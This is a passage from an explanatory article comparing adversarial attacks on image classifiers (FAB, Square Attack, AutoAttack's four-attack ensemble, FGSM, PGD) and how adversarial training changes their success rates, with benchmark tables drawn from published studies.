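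After the last iteration, FAB interpolates three times between its best image and the original to reduce the change slightly further. Step 3 is the main difference from DeepFool, an earlier minimum-norm attack that moves toward the boundary from its current image. Including the original image in the average keeps FAB from drifting along the boundary to a distant crossing point.

On the curve $m(t) = 0.1 - t + 1.2t^2$, the linear estimate takes FAB to about $t = 0.1$, and a second estimate takes it to about 0.1158. The boundary is at 0.1162, so a slight overshoot crosses it. The resulting change uses less than an eighth of the budget, whereas FGSM used all of it and failed.

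FAB has no step size, and multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change its distance formula because the constant cancels out. One run also gives the robust accuracy at every budget, because the evaluator can count how many of the distances found are within each limit. FAB still relies on gradients, and each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The untargeted version also needs a gradient for every class, which is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class at a time.

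### Square Attack: no gradients at all

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a black-box attack based on random search. It computes no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot affect it.

The L∞ version begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it moves each colour channel up or down by ε at random. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random square in the image.
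2. For each colour channel, pick +ε or −ε at random and set the change to that value throughout the square.
3. Run the network, and keep the new image if the margin has fallen.
4. Stop if the network now misclassifies the image.

Every colour value therefore differs from the original by exactly ε, as with FGSM, except where that would take it outside the pixel range. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose square blocks because convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding filters, are especially sensitive to them.

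The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, for much the same reason that APGD reduces its step size. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the pixels, and this share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. On a 32 × 32 image, the side length falls from 29 pixels to 4. The schedule comes from a version with 10,000 queries and has two more halvings, which AutoAttack doesn't reach because it stops at 5,000 queries.

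### How AutoAttack combines the four

The standard version runs the attacks in this order:

| Attack | Targets | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | None | 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9 wrong classes | 100 iterations per class |
| FAB, targeted | 9 wrong classes | 100 iterations per class |
| Square Attack | None | 5,000 queries |

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five restarts of the untargeted attack. With APGD and the DLR loss, the targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On MNIST the untargeted attack usually did better, but Square Attack was stronger still.

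One success is enough to break an image, so if $B_1, \dots, B_4$ are the sets of correctly classified images that each attack breaks, $n$ is the number of test images and $A$ is the clean accuracy, AutoAttack reports

$$R = A - \frac{|B_1 \cup B_2 \cup B_3 \cup B_4|}{n}.$$

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under its strongest single attack, and it is lower if the other attacks break images that the strongest one misses. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, robust accuracy is 44.28% under targeted APGD alone and 44.04% under all four attacks together. Of the 10,000 test images, the other three attacks therefore broke 24 that targeted APGD missed.

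AutoAttack passes an image to the next attack only if all the earlier ones failed. This saves time without changing how it counts successes. Most of the computation therefore goes into images that are hard to attack. With the settings above, an image that survives every attack takes about 7,800 forward passes (5,000 of them for Square Attack) and 1,900 backward passes.

Croce and Hein use another version of AutoAttack for networks with a random component, which may classify the same image differently each time. In this version, APGD averages 20 gradients at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation, and uses only the untargeted losses. Square Attack averages its margin over 20 forward passes and stops after 1,000 iterations. They leave out FAB because its images lie so close to the boundary that a small random variation can restore the correct prediction. Cross-entropy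 does slightly better than DLR on these networks, perhaps because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the first error.

Croce and Hein then classified each attacked image five times and kept the attack that caused the most errors. The public software apparently evaluates each image only once, according to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose *AutoAttackFix* is a modified version of it. Since September 2021, AutoAttack has included automatic checks for networks on which its standard version may be unsuitable, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

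### Are all four attacks necessary?

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each attack adds when AutoAttack runs them in order. The tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and four networks. Three of the networks were adversarially trained. The fourth relies on gradient masking, so its gradients are of little use to an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

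The percentages below are cumulative success rates over all 1,000 images. They appear to include images that the network misclassified before any attack, since they are close to the total error rates that others have measured. The last two columns give the average number of forward and backward passes per image.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | + targeted APGD | + FAB | + Square Attack | Passes, first two attacks | Passes, all four |
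|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 1,440 | 6,683 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 1,260 | 5,791 |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.0% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 1,261 | 5,746 |
| ResNet-18 with masked gradients | 65.6% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 610 | 1,766 |

On the adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square Attack together broke one more image out of 3,000 and took more than three quarters of the computation. On the network with masked gradients, Square Attack added almost ten percentage points to the success rate. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust networks and using the full sequence when an evaluator suspects gradient masking.

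However, an evaluator may not know in advance which kind of network they are testing. A defence with masked gradients looks robust to a gradient-based attack, and AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly to expose this. The sample here is also too small to detect gains like the 24 images in 10,000 on Mądry and colleagues' network, which would amount to two or three images in this sample. Gains this small rarely matter for judging one network, though they can change the order of two close entries on a leaderboard.

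FAB adds very little partly because it runs third, after targeted APGD has already fooled the network on nearly all the same images. When run alone on Mądry and colleagues' network, FAB leaves a robust accuracy of 44.75%, within half a point of targeted APGD's result.

Targeted APGD takes a lot of computation because it needs nine runs. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, ESANN 2026) proposes a single untargeted run that gets close to the same result. The method uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR for the main run. A refined version first takes a few steps with a targeted loss to find a better starting point.

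On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, the refined version reduced robust accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds. Targeted APGD reduced it to 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. Ordinary untargeted APGD with DLR was as fast as the refined version but reduced it only to 68.23%. But on a network for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the refined version left robust accuracy 0.7 points higher than targeted APGD did. On four RobustBench networks, where Al-Najjar and Jelasity used five restarts, it took a little over half as long as targeted APGD, compared with a seventh as long on the first network.

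Researchers had found ways to save a lot of computation years earlier. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested nearly 50 defences with a method that adapts to each network. It records which starting directions led to adversarial examples in the first round and favours them in later ones. At each restart it also drops more of the images with the lowest loss, which are the least likely to produce adversarial examples.

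Its robust accuracies were about 0.1 points lower than AutoAttack's on average, with 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. Much of the reduction in forward passes comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack, which account for about 6,800 of the 7,800 that AutoAttack runs on an image it can't break. On several networks where ordinary PGD had greatly overestimated robustness, the reduction in forward passes was less than threefold.

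AutoAttack's combination of attacks was also chosen by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice with a procedure that repeatedly adds whichever attack breaks the most additional images per iteration. For L2 budgets, it selected three attacks, two of them forms of APGD. It left out FAB, and Square Attack was not among the candidates. The resulting ensembles matched or beat existing ones on all but one of 45 leading RobustBench defences, but the improvements were often small. For example, robust accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 network in their comparison was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.53% under the new ensemble, a difference of five images in 10,000.

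## How often do the attacks fool a normally trained classifier?

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, PGD and AutoAttack fool a normally trained classifier on almost every image. FGSM's success rate varies far more from network to network, and was about 95% in one study and about 66% in another.

The 95% figure comes from Lorenz and colleagues, who trained WideResNet-28-10 networks (28 layers, ten times the standard width) without any robustness measures and then attacked them. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, and celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ at the same three sizes. The networks sorted the portraits into four classes by hair colour. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent. The basic iterative method is essentially PGD without the random start.

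| Dataset | FGSM | Basic iterative method | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.08 | 99.37 | 99.27 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.95 | 99.95 | 99.95 | 100 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 99.95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA-HQ, 32 pixels | 78.59 | 95.91 | 90.93 | 100 |
| CelebA-HQ, 64 pixels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
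| CelebA-HQ, 128 pixels | 95.74 | 99.95 | 99.76 | 100 |

These rates are shares of all samples. Lorenz and colleagues describe a random sample of 1,500 images per attack, but some samples must have been larger, because one failure in 1,500 gives 99.93%, and a rate of 99.95% requires at least 1,800 images. They state the budget of 8/255 only for AutoAttack, though they presumably used the same one for FGSM and PGD, and they don't give PGD's number of steps.

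On CIFAR-10, PGD and AutoAttack differ by about 11 images in 1,500 in how many fool the classifier. FGSM and PGD differ by about 63 images, which is too many to attribute to chance.

### Why FGSM does worse on other networks

Mądry and colleagues also attacked two normally trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, a standard ResNet and a version ten times as wide. The success rates below cover only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack.

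| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | FGSM success rate | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 70.3% | 99.1% |
| Ten times as wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 96.3% |

The two studies roughly agree about PGD, but their FGSM results on wide networks differ by nearly 30 points.

The choice of denominator can't explain this. If Lorenz and colleagues counted images that their network misclassified even before the attack, then with a clean accuracy of 87%, FGSM's success rate on the remaining images would be $1 - 4.92/87$, or 94.3%. This is less than a percentage point below the published figure.

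Architecture probably doesn't explain much either, because both networks in question here are wide. The wider of Mądry and colleagues' networks has layers of 16, 160, 320 and 640 filters, the same widths as a WideResNet-28-10. They do report that extra capacity alone gives some resistance to one-step attacks, and in their experiments widening the network raised accuracy under FGSM by five percentage points.

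The remaining possible explanation is the difference in training. Mądry and colleagues trained on randomly cropped and flipped images and standardised each image's pixel values. Lorenz and colleagues used what they call the plain CIFAR-10 training set, and their network was eight points less accurate. A less accurate network probably has more images that it only just classifies correctly, and even a step in a poorly chosen direction can make it misclassify them. This is the most likely explanation, but neither paper tests it.

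When FGSM fails on these networks, it misses adversarial examples that exist, since PGD found them within the same budget for more than 96% of the images. FGSM may fail partly because it overshoots, as changes much smaller than 8/255 are usually enough to fool a normally trained network.

FGSM did much better on digits. With a budget of 0.3, it cut the accuracy of a normally trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues from 99.2% to 6.4%, a success rate of 93.5%. A single success rate for FGSM on undefended networks therefore isn't very meaningful.

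Results can also differ because something went wrong with the attack. In *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, Pham, Ho and Doan (2025) attacked six undefended network designs with a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one. On ImageNet, their 100-step PGD was weaker than FGSM on three of the six. DenseNet121, for example, was 62.5% accurate under FGSM and 81.25% under PGD, but only 3.12% under the basic iterative method, which used the same budget and step size as PGD.

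A random start can't plausibly account for a 78-point difference, so these PGD figures look more like the result of a fault in the setup than evidence about PGD. The sample was apparently small too, since every ImageNet percentage for these attacks is a multiple of 1/64.

### Saturation

On 64-pixel ImageNet pictures, all the attacks in the first table score 100%, so that row doesn't show which is strongest. This saturation can affect even an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack's parts separately on an undefended ResNet-152 with a clean accuracy of 95.8%. With a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255) and 1,024 images, the two APGD attacks and FAB each reduced robust accuracy to zero, and Square Attack reduced it to 0.2%, or two images.

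It helps to think of each image as having some smallest change that causes an error. Let $F(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images for which that change is no larger than ε. A perfect attack with budget ε succeeds on a share $F(\varepsilon)$ of the images. An attack that always needs $k$ times the smallest possible change succeeds on only $F(\varepsilon/k)$, so it trails by

$$F(\varepsilon) - F(\varepsilon/k).$$

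If the budget is so large that the classifier can already be fooled on nearly every image at $\varepsilon/k$, both terms are close to 1 and their difference is close to 0. The weaker attack still uses its budget as inefficiently as before, but this no longer affects the test result.

Lorenz and colleagues repeated their AutoAttack runs at smaller budgets, and the results give a rough idea of $F$ on real networks. At 8/255, every success rate was 100%.

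| Dataset | 4/255 | 2/255 | 1/255 | 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 94.41% | 56.39% | 23.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.90% | 97.28% | 73.65% | 38.97% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 99.95% | 100% | 99.67% | 92.78% |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 100% | 100% | 99.95% | 98.40% |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.47% |
| CelebA-HQ, 32 pixels | 99.43% | 68.26% | 27.70% | 10.91% |
| CelebA-HQ, 64 pixels | 100% | 99.31% | 69.94% | 28.14% |
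| CelebA-HQ, 128 pixels | 100% | 100% | 98.02% | 61.98% |

(For ImageNet at 128 pixels, the paper prints 98.47% at 2/255 and 100% at 0.5/255. Its detection figures, which are products of the success rate and the detector's miss rate, only work out if those two are the other way round, as they are here.)

Based on the CIFAR-10 row, an attack that needed exactly twice AutoAttack's budget on every image would also score 100% at 8/255, so a comparison at that budget would miss the twofold difference in strength. The weaker attack would trail AutoAttack by 5.6 points at 4/255, 38 at 2/255 and 33 at 1/255.

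The same row puts FGSM's 95.08% in perspective. AutoAttack fooled about as many images with a quarter of the budget.

The 32-pixel CelebA-HQ network is the hardest to fool in the sweep and shows the largest differences between attacks at 8/255. FGSM had a success rate of 78.59% and PGD 90.93%, while AutoAttack reached 99.43% at 4/255. The basic iterative method beat PGD by five percentage points, so a better-configured PGD would probably have come closer to AutoAttack.

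Larger images are easier to attack. At 0.5/255, AutoAttack's success rate on CelebA-HQ rises from 11% to 28% when the side length doubles, and to 62% when it doubles again. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, in which small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. Having more classes also seems to make attacks easier. On 32-pixel images, also at 0.5/255, the success rate is 23% with 10 classes, 39% with 100 and 93% with 1,000. Those networks also differ in clean accuracy, so the number of classes may not fully explain the increase.

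Whether the success rate includes images that the network misclassified before the attack hardly mattered at 8/255, but it matters more at smaller budgets. The CelebA-HQ networks had a clean accuracy of 91%. If the 10.91% success rate at 32 pixels includes the 9% of images they already got wrong, AutoAttack fooled them on only about 2% of the rest. For CIFAR-10 at 0.5/255, the published 23.14% could likewise mean a success rate as low as 11.7% on correctly classified images.

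Attack budgets also have a practical minimum, because saving an image to an ordinary 8-bit file removes any change of less than half a brightness level. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* includes a budget of $10^{-5}$, about one four-hundredth of a level. A test at that budget can still compare networks, but saving the images to 8-bit files would remove the changes that fool the classifier.

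### Where FGSM falls behind

Lorenz and colleagues varied the budget only for AutoAttack, so their results don't show the budget at which FGSM starts to fall behind PGD on a normally trained network. The two attacks are almost equally successful at very small budgets, but at 8/255 Mądry and colleagues' wide network is already 29 percentage points more accurate under FGSM than under PGD.

*SORA* (2026) measured both attacks across a range of budgets, but on adversarially trained networks. These are the accuracies for one trained with ten-step PGD:

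| Budget | FGSM | PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 70.87% | 70.50% | 0.4 points |
| 5/255 | 64.14% | 63.10% | 1.0 |
| 9/255 | 50.86% | 45.94% | 4.9 |
| 13/255 | 40.66% | 30.32% | 10.3 |
| 17/255 | 31.47% | 16.96% | 14.5 |

The gap should open at a smaller perturbation size on a normally trained network. At 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' wide network had a gap of 29 points after normal training but only 10 after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, FGSM most likely falls behind between 1/255 and 4/255, where AutoAttack's success rate climbs most steeply, but that is a guess from neighbouring results.

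Settling this would require running FGSM and PGD on the same undefended network at closely spaced budgets. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a suitable design, with 35 budgets on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 17/255, spaced half a brightness level apart. PGD's step size has to change with the budget, because a fixed step of 2/255 would cross the whole ε-box at a budget of 1/255. The paper sets the step to $2.5\varepsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, as Mądry and colleagues also did. The steps add up to 2.5ε, enough to cross the 2ε-wide box from any starting point.

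### A benchmark that chose weaker attacks

Saturation also makes it hard to compare networks, since they all score close to zero. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness. They found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all the networks without adversarial training below an accuracy of 0.1, a success rate they considered too high for their purposes. They also cited earlier complaints that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

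They chose FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255 instead. Their score divides the accuracy under each attack by the clean accuracy $A$ and takes the geometric mean:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \sqrt{\frac{R_{\mathrm{FGSM}}}{A} \cdot \frac{R_{\mathrm{PGD}}}{A}}.$$

The average score over all the models was 0.2, the same as for a network that keeps 40% of its accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD. This score overstates how many images are still classified correctly under PGD. Under AutoAttack, the average fell to 0.04.

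The models ranked in broadly similar order on the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most of Hesse and colleagues' conclusions about training methods and architectures also held under both measures, but some groups of models changed position a great deal. The first four rows below compare 19 standard networks with counterparts trained by three recipes, A1, A2 and A3, none of which is a form of adversarial training. The last row comes from a separate comparison of 11 models.

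| Models | FGSM and PGD score | AutoAttack score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A3 (100 passes through the training data) | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| A2 (300 passes) | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A1 (600 passes) | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The A1 networks score almost as robust as adversarially trained ones against FGSM and PGD, but AutoAttack fools them on nearly all images. Scores under the weaker FGSM and PGD protocol vary across models, though much of this variation reflects how poorly the two attacks search for adversarial examples on particular networks.

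The last row is odd, because a stronger attack with the same budget shouldn't leave more images correctly classified. AutoAttack probably ran at a smaller budget, perhaps the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. If so, the normally trained networks' accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack even at half the budget used for FGSM and PGD.

Lowering the budget further would have been a better way to separate them, because it makes the success rates differ again without weakening the attack's search. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) takes this approach, running AutoAttack at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 to see how accuracy declines as the budget grows. Ordinary ImageNet networks might need budgets below 1/255, because AutoAttack still fooled them on more than 99% of images at 1/255 in Lorenz and colleagues' sweep.

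## How does adversarial training change the success rates?

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, adversarial training typically cuts AutoAttack's success rate from 100% to about 50%, or to about 21% for the best published networks. PGD's success rate falls by a similar amount. With neither rate close to 100%, a difference between the attacks can show up, and on soundly trained networks it is usually a few percentage points.

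### The min-max objective

Normal training looks for weights that make the loss small on unmodified images. Mądry and colleagues instead look for weights that make it small on the worst image in each ε-box:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, c)\right].$$

θ denotes the network's weights, δ the change to the image, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over images $x$ with correct classes $c$. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it.

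If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy loss is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the correct class has more than half of the probability everywhere in the box, so no allowed change can fool the network. PGD can't prove that the maximum is this low, because it finds a high point of the loss but not necessarily the highest.

For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, one update of the weights goes as follows:

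1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image with PGD, using a random start, seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the average loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Hold the attacked images fixed and change the weights slightly to lower that loss.

The weights change after each batch, so the next batch needs a new attack. PGD runs only once each time an image comes up in training. Restarts would add little, because the image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

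Step 4 doesn't account for how new weights also move the worst point in the box. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut because, at a maximum, moving the point slightly has almost no effect on the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. The theorem requires a smooth loss and the exact maximum, but common network components put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

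Adversarial training also requires a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although networks of that size could learn the task from unmodified images.

### Success rates before and after

Two studies attacked both normally and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. One is by Mądry and colleagues. The other, *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026), ran FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack on the same wide networks and averaged the results over three training runs. The success rates below cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

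| Network | Training | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, wide | Normal | 65.7% | 96.3% | – |
| Mądry and colleagues, wide | Adversarial | 35.7% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Yi and colleagues | Normal | 94.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Yi and colleagues | Adversarial | 33.6% | 54.5% | 56.0% |

(PGD takes 20 steps in both adversarial rows. The AutoAttack figure for Mądry and colleagues' network comes from Croce and Hein, whose clean accuracy for it is slightly lower than the 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues give, so the two tests may have used slightly different copies. Yi and colleagues' rates use the clean accuracy at the end of training.)

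On Mądry and colleagues' network, PGD with seven steps succeeds on 42.7% of the images, almost five percentage points fewer than with 20. On Yi and colleagues' network, going from 20 steps to 40 raises the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

Yi and colleagues report robust accuracies of 54.11% under FGSM, 37.06% under 20-step PGD, 36.73% under 40-step PGD and 35.89% under AutoAttack. These are low by current standards, probably partly because the training didn't use random crops and flips. Their method computes and stores information about each training image in advance, and altering the images would make that information wrong.

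### Why one step should find more

Normal training doesn't directly limit the loss near a training image, so the loss can have tall peaks inside the ε-box that the slope at the original image doesn't reveal. PGD training finds many of these peaks and adjusts the weights to lower them. The loss should then be closer to linear within the box, and FGSM's single step should land nearer to where PGD ends up.

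On the earlier curve, $m(t) = 0.1 - t + 1.2t^2$, FGSM failed because it stepped over a dip in the margin. PGD training would find the dip and raise the margin there. Suppose that after many updates the margin follows

$$m(t) = a - 0.5t + 0.1t^2.$$

This curve falls all the way from $t = -1$ to $t = 1$, so its lowest point in the box is exactly where FGSM lands. If $a = 0.3$, the margin there is −0.1 and both attacks succeed. If $a = 0.6$, it is 0.2 and both fail. (Training on FGSM images needn't remove the dip, because FGSM never visits it, which is one way single-step training can go wrong.)

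The counts of fooled images give mixed support for this. On Mądry and colleagues' wide network, FGSM fools 68% as many images as PGD after normal training and 75% as many after adversarial training. On Yi and colleagues' networks, the ratio falls from 94% to 62%.

Success rates are a poor measure of linearity, though. A normally trained network can be so easy to fool that even a step in a poor direction works, as FGSM's 94.3% success rate suggests. Comparing how much FGSM and PGD raise the loss on the same images would be more informative.

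The *SORA* measurements on a PGD-trained network support the linear account more strongly. FGSM and PGD performed almost equally at 3/255 but differed more at larger budgets, so the loss is probably close to linear near the image and less so towards the usual 8/255 limit.

### Reported accuracy and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack's results with the robust accuracies in the original papers, most of which used some form of PGD. The five networks below were trained with ordinary adversarial training or close variants. TRADES, for example, adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output probabilities, and Carmon and colleagues used extra training data. The first four networks were tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or 0.031, and the last on ImageNet at 4/255.

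| Network | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
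| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 63.4% | 33.38% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |

AutoAttack lowers the reported figures by between 3.0 and 5.8 points. In terms of success rates on correctly classified images, it raises the figure for Carmon and colleagues' network from 30.3% to 33.6%, and for the ImageNet network from 47.4% to 56.5%. (Some papers reported results for only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet images, so small differences may be due to the sample. A sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.4 points, too little to explain a drop of 5.8.)

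Targeted APGD with the DLR loss, which tries each wrong class in turn, causes most of the drop on four of the five networks. APGD with cross-entropy, the loss that PGD normally uses, gives results within about one point of the reported figures for the networks from Carmon and colleagues, Rice and colleagues, and TRADES. The targeted attack then adds another two to four points to the drop. The exception is Mądry and colleagues' network, where APGD with cross-entropy accounts for 2.3 of the 3 points.

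PGD can match AutoAttack when run with enough iterations and restarts. Qin and colleagues tested their own CIFAR-10 network with 200 iterations and 180 restarts and reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack measured 52.84%. This was the only one of 49 networks for which AutoAttack didn't lower the reported figure. On soundly trained networks, PGD's shortfall therefore depends largely on how the evaluator runs it. This doesn't hold for networks with masked gradients, where the two attacks can differ by tens of percentage points.

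### The four attacks break nearly the same images

Two attacks with equal success rates could in principle fool different images. Croce and Hein's results for Mądry and colleagues' network rule this out there. These are the numbers of correctly classified test images that each attack breaks, out of 8,714:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Images broken |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 4,239 |
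| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 4,286 |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 4,239 |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 3,404 |
| Any of the four | 44.04% | 4,310 |

If the two APGD attacks broke completely different images, they would break 8,525 between them. But all four attacks together break only 4,310, so the two must share at least

$$4{,}239 + 4{,}286 - 4{,}310 = 4{,}215$$

images, or 99.4% of those that APGD breaks with cross-entropy. The same calculation shows that at least 3,380 of Square Attack's 3,404 images also fall to targeted APGD, although Square Attack uses no gradients. At least 3,238 images fall to every one of the four.

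The overlap is even greater on the other CIFAR-10 networks in the previous table. Of the 10,000 images, targeted APGD misses one that another attack breaks on Carmon and colleagues' network, one on Rice and colleagues' network and two on the TRADES network.

Most images therefore seem to be broken either by any competent attack or by none. This gives some confidence in the measured success rates, but it doesn't prove that the surviving images are safe. Three of the four attacks follow gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, breaks far fewer images on its own.

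Attacks newer than AutoAttack succeed only slightly more often against adversarially trained networks. The top-ranked network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under a newer attack called MALT, a difference of one image in 10,000.

### Evidence from a controlled benchmark

Published networks differ in architecture, training schedule and amount of data, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effect of the training method. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) held these factors fixed while testing more than 20 training methods, most of them designed to need less computation than PGD training. They trained each network three times without extra data, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The table below shows their results for standard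 PGD training, with the last two columns converting them to success rates on correctly classified images.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Success rate, PGD with 50 steps | Success rate, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35% | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11% | 26.68% | 25.82% | 21.44% | 56.3% | 63.7% |
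| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.37% | 23.36% | 22.78% | 17.04% | 55.7% | 66.8% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, taking five times as many PGD steps lowers robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and switching to AutoAttack lowers it by another 5.7. On CIFAR-10, the gap between 50-step PGD and AutoAttack is only two points. One plausible reason for the larger gap on Tiny-ImageNet is that it has more classes, so targeted attacks have more incorrect classes to target.

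Yi and colleagues found a much smaller gap on Tiny-ImageNet, with 25.83% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 25.34% under AutoAttack. They may have used a smaller budget for that dataset, since even their normally trained network kept 7.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Pan and Yao don't state their budget, but they describe using strong label smoothing, which trains a network to put less than full probability on the correct class. This may make cross-entropy a worse guide for PGD. Neither group tested these explanations, so the gap on one network is only weak evidence of the gap on another.

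When two training methods perform similarly, the choice of attack can change which one comes out ahead. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao compared LIET, a single-step method, with a version of PGD training that averages the weights during training. LIET had the higher accuracy under 50-step PGD (55.97% to 54.17%) but the lower accuracy under AutoAttack (49.99% to 50.49%). LIET was much faster to train, though, taking 2,605 seconds against 7,027.

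### The leading networks

As of April 2026, RobustBench ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%, so AutoAttack succeeds on 21.3% of the images the network classified correctly before the attack. The success rate was 49.5% on Mądry and colleagues' network.

The second-placed network has a higher AutoAttack score (75.28%) than the first. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added component, MeanSparse, that removes small variations in the network's internal features. This can also remove gradients an attack needs, so evaluators ran APGD with an approximate gradient for MeanSparse. Robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. RobustBench ranks by this lower figure.

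*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) lists 62.12% as the highest accuracy under AutoAttack for ImageNet at 4/255. The network is again a MeanSparse version of an existing one, and its clean accuracy is 78.80%. AutoAttack's success rate on it is therefore 21.2%, compared with 56.5% on Engstrom and colleagues' network.

That ImageNet score may be too high. The adapted attack lowered MeanSparse's score by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100, and a similar loss on ImageNet would lower the score there to about 60%.

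A different weakness of the CIFAR-10 record is that Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. Pan and Yao warn that synthetic sets of this size can make the distinction between training and test images less clear and make robustness look better than it is. These scores are also not especially new, since the most recent network on RobustBench dates from 2024, according to Bunzel.

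### Testing beyond the training budget

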